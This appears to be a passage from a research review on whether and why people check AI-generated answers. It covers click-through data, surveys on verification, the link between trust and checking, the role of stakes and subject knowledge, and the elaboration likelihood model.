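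The odds of clicking varied more between people than between the two kinds of page. Someone one standard deviation above average in readiness to click had about five times the average person's odds of clicking. The analysis did not include need for cognition or knowledge of the subject, either of which might help explain the differences between people.

The records probably miss some checking. The researchers repeated the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, so some participants may have seen a different page in March. They also counted only the first three sources cited in each summary. The records would also miss someone who checked a claim by running a new search or asking a friend.

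Readers can also inspect a source without opening it, because hovering over a reference can bring up a preview. In the user study from *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people hovered over references more often than they clicked on them. ChatGPT had the highest rates of the AI systems studied, about 22 percent for hovering and 12 percent for clicking. People were mostly satisfied with the answers even when a system's references were less accurate.

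Many people seem to check AI answers without using the sources the AI cites. In Lee and colleagues' survey of workers, 114 described comparing an AI's output with outside material, such as a hospital's own guidelines on diabetes, but only 23 described checking the AI's cited sources. The chatbot users in *The Decision to Verify* also made little use of the links the chatbot supplied. Clicks on cited sources are therefore a poor measure of how much people check overall.

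### What people say they do

People report far more clicking than Pew recorded. Tobitt (2025), in *Survey suggests readers still click on links after reading Google AI Overview*, describes a marketing agency's survey of 1,000 American adults. After reading an AI summary, 13.3 percent said they clicked a link every time and another 30.5 percent said they often did. If everyone searched equally often, the first group alone would click on about 13 percent of all visits, but Pew recorded clicks on only about 9 percent of visits across all its participants. Unless people who say they always click search unusually rarely, many of them must be overstating how often they click.

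Estimates of how often people check AI answers also depend on the question asked. In a representative survey of 1,000 American AI users, reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), 39 people said they never verified AI answers, 14 said they always did and 947 said they did some of the time. In a survey by the security company F-Secure (2026), 35.5 percent of people said they rarely or never checked a chatbot's answers, although 89.5 percent considered checking fully or mostly their own responsibility. Someone who checks one answer in fifty could truthfully say "some of the time" in the first survey and "rarely" in the second.

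The share of people who say they click through from a chatbot to the original news source depends on whether a survey counts everyone or only those who use chatbots for news. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports a survey in 27 countries by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. Among all respondents, 4 percent said they always or often click through from a chatbot, compared with 19 percent for search engines. But just 9 percent used chatbots for news. According to Press Gazette, 42 percent of those users said they always or often click through, ranging from 26 percent in Denmark to 56 percent in South Korea.

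People who click through from a chatbot's answer to a source are not always checking the answer. The most common reason chatbot users gave for clicking was wanting more detail (51 percent). The Decoder reports that 44 percent wanted to verify facts and 43 percent wanted to check the source, more than among users of search engines or social media. People who use chatbots for news tend to be unusually interested in news, so other chatbot users may check less.

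### Do people who trust AI check it less?

In an earlier survey of six countries, reported in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 46 percent of people who trusted AI search answers said they always or often clicked through to the sources, compared with 20 percent of those who distrusted them. If people clicked links mainly to test doubtful answers, we would expect the opposite.

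The institute suggests that people may use the links to read more about a subject, or may come to trust the answers because the sources confirm them. People who distrust AI answers may also ignore them, and so have no reason to check. This could be a large group. In an August 2025 survey for Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, 46 percent of people who had seen the summaries had little or no trust in them. A low rate of clicking therefore does not show that readers believe the answers.

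In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan and colleagues recorded what people did, and their result was closer to that of Lee and colleagues. Participants who already trusted chatbots were less likely to check an answer against other sources, particularly sources other than AI tools. The two results are compatible, because someone who trusts AI may follow its links to learn more and still see no need to check its answers elsewhere.

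A system's stated confidence could have a similar effect. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight AI users. One took a high-confidence label to mean that the system had already verified its answer, so she would not need to. Another said the label would help him decide how much research to do himself.

### Stakes and knowledge

People consistently say that they check more when more is at stake. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 39 percent said that high stakes prompted them to verify an answer. Participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) said they often skipped checking for simple facts and for matters that did not affect them. Some people who told the Reuters Institute why they trusted AI search answers said they also compared the answers with other sources.

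Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 5,151 people judged a chatbot's answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. People were sceptical of the medical answers whether or not the chatbot displayed sources or a level of confidence. That fits the prediction about stakes, but the researchers measured people's opinions of the answers, not whether they checked them. People may also have heard more warnings about medical advice from AI than about gardening tips.

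The effect of subject knowledge on checking is less clear, because knowledge can make people either more or less likely to check. One participant in the hallucination study verified answers only when they seemed "wrong or unclear", which requires enough knowledge to notice a problem. Lack of knowledge was also the most common explanation for not checking. But another participant was more likely to verify an answer they couldn't judge from what they already knew. A beginner may also open several pages and still miss a mistake that an expert might spot at once without opening any.

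The elaboration likelihood model predicts that experts will judge an AI's answer better, but it doesn't predict that they will look more things up. Yazan and colleagues found some support for this. People who understood chatbots better were no more likely to check other sources, but they gave more accurate answers when the chatbot was wrong.

Conversation records can capture some questioning that browsing records miss. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used an AI model to classify 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. When Claude produced something such as a document or an app, users were more likely to have explained their goal (by 14.7 percentage points), but less likely to check facts (by 3.7 points) or ask Claude to explain its reasoning (by 3.1 points).

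Users may treat a polished result as a cue that the work is sound. Anthropic also points out that users might have tested an app by running it, shown a draft to a colleague, or cared more about appearance than facts. The conversations do not record how much the result mattered to the user, so they cannot show whether people relied less on polish when the result mattered more.

### Why a skipped check is hard to interpret

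If people do check more when the stakes are high, this is only weak support for the elaboration likelihood model, because they would do the same if they simply weighed the time a check takes against the time it is likely to save. Suppose, using invented figures, that an answer has a 5 percent chance of being wrong and that a two-minute check would reveal any mistake. If a mistake would waste ten minutes, checking saves half a minute on average, which is less than the two minutes it takes. If a mistake would waste an eight-hour day, checking saves 24 minutes on average. Someone who reasons this way checks more as the stakes rise, without switching from relying on cues to evaluating arguments.

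Skipping a link can therefore be a sensible judgement that the answer is good enough, just as deferring to an expert can be. It can also be a mistake, particularly if the person misjudges how often the AI is right. The experiments with and without feedback suggest that such misjudgements can persist without correction.

Neither the Pew records nor the survey of knowledge workers included an independent check of whether the AI's answers were correct. To separate sensible shortcuts from careless ones, researchers would need to record what people do with real answers, ask how much each answer matters to them, and have experts assess the answers afterwards. If the elaboration likelihood model is right, people should favor good answers over bad ones more strongly when the answers matter more to them, at least if they know enough to tell the two apart.
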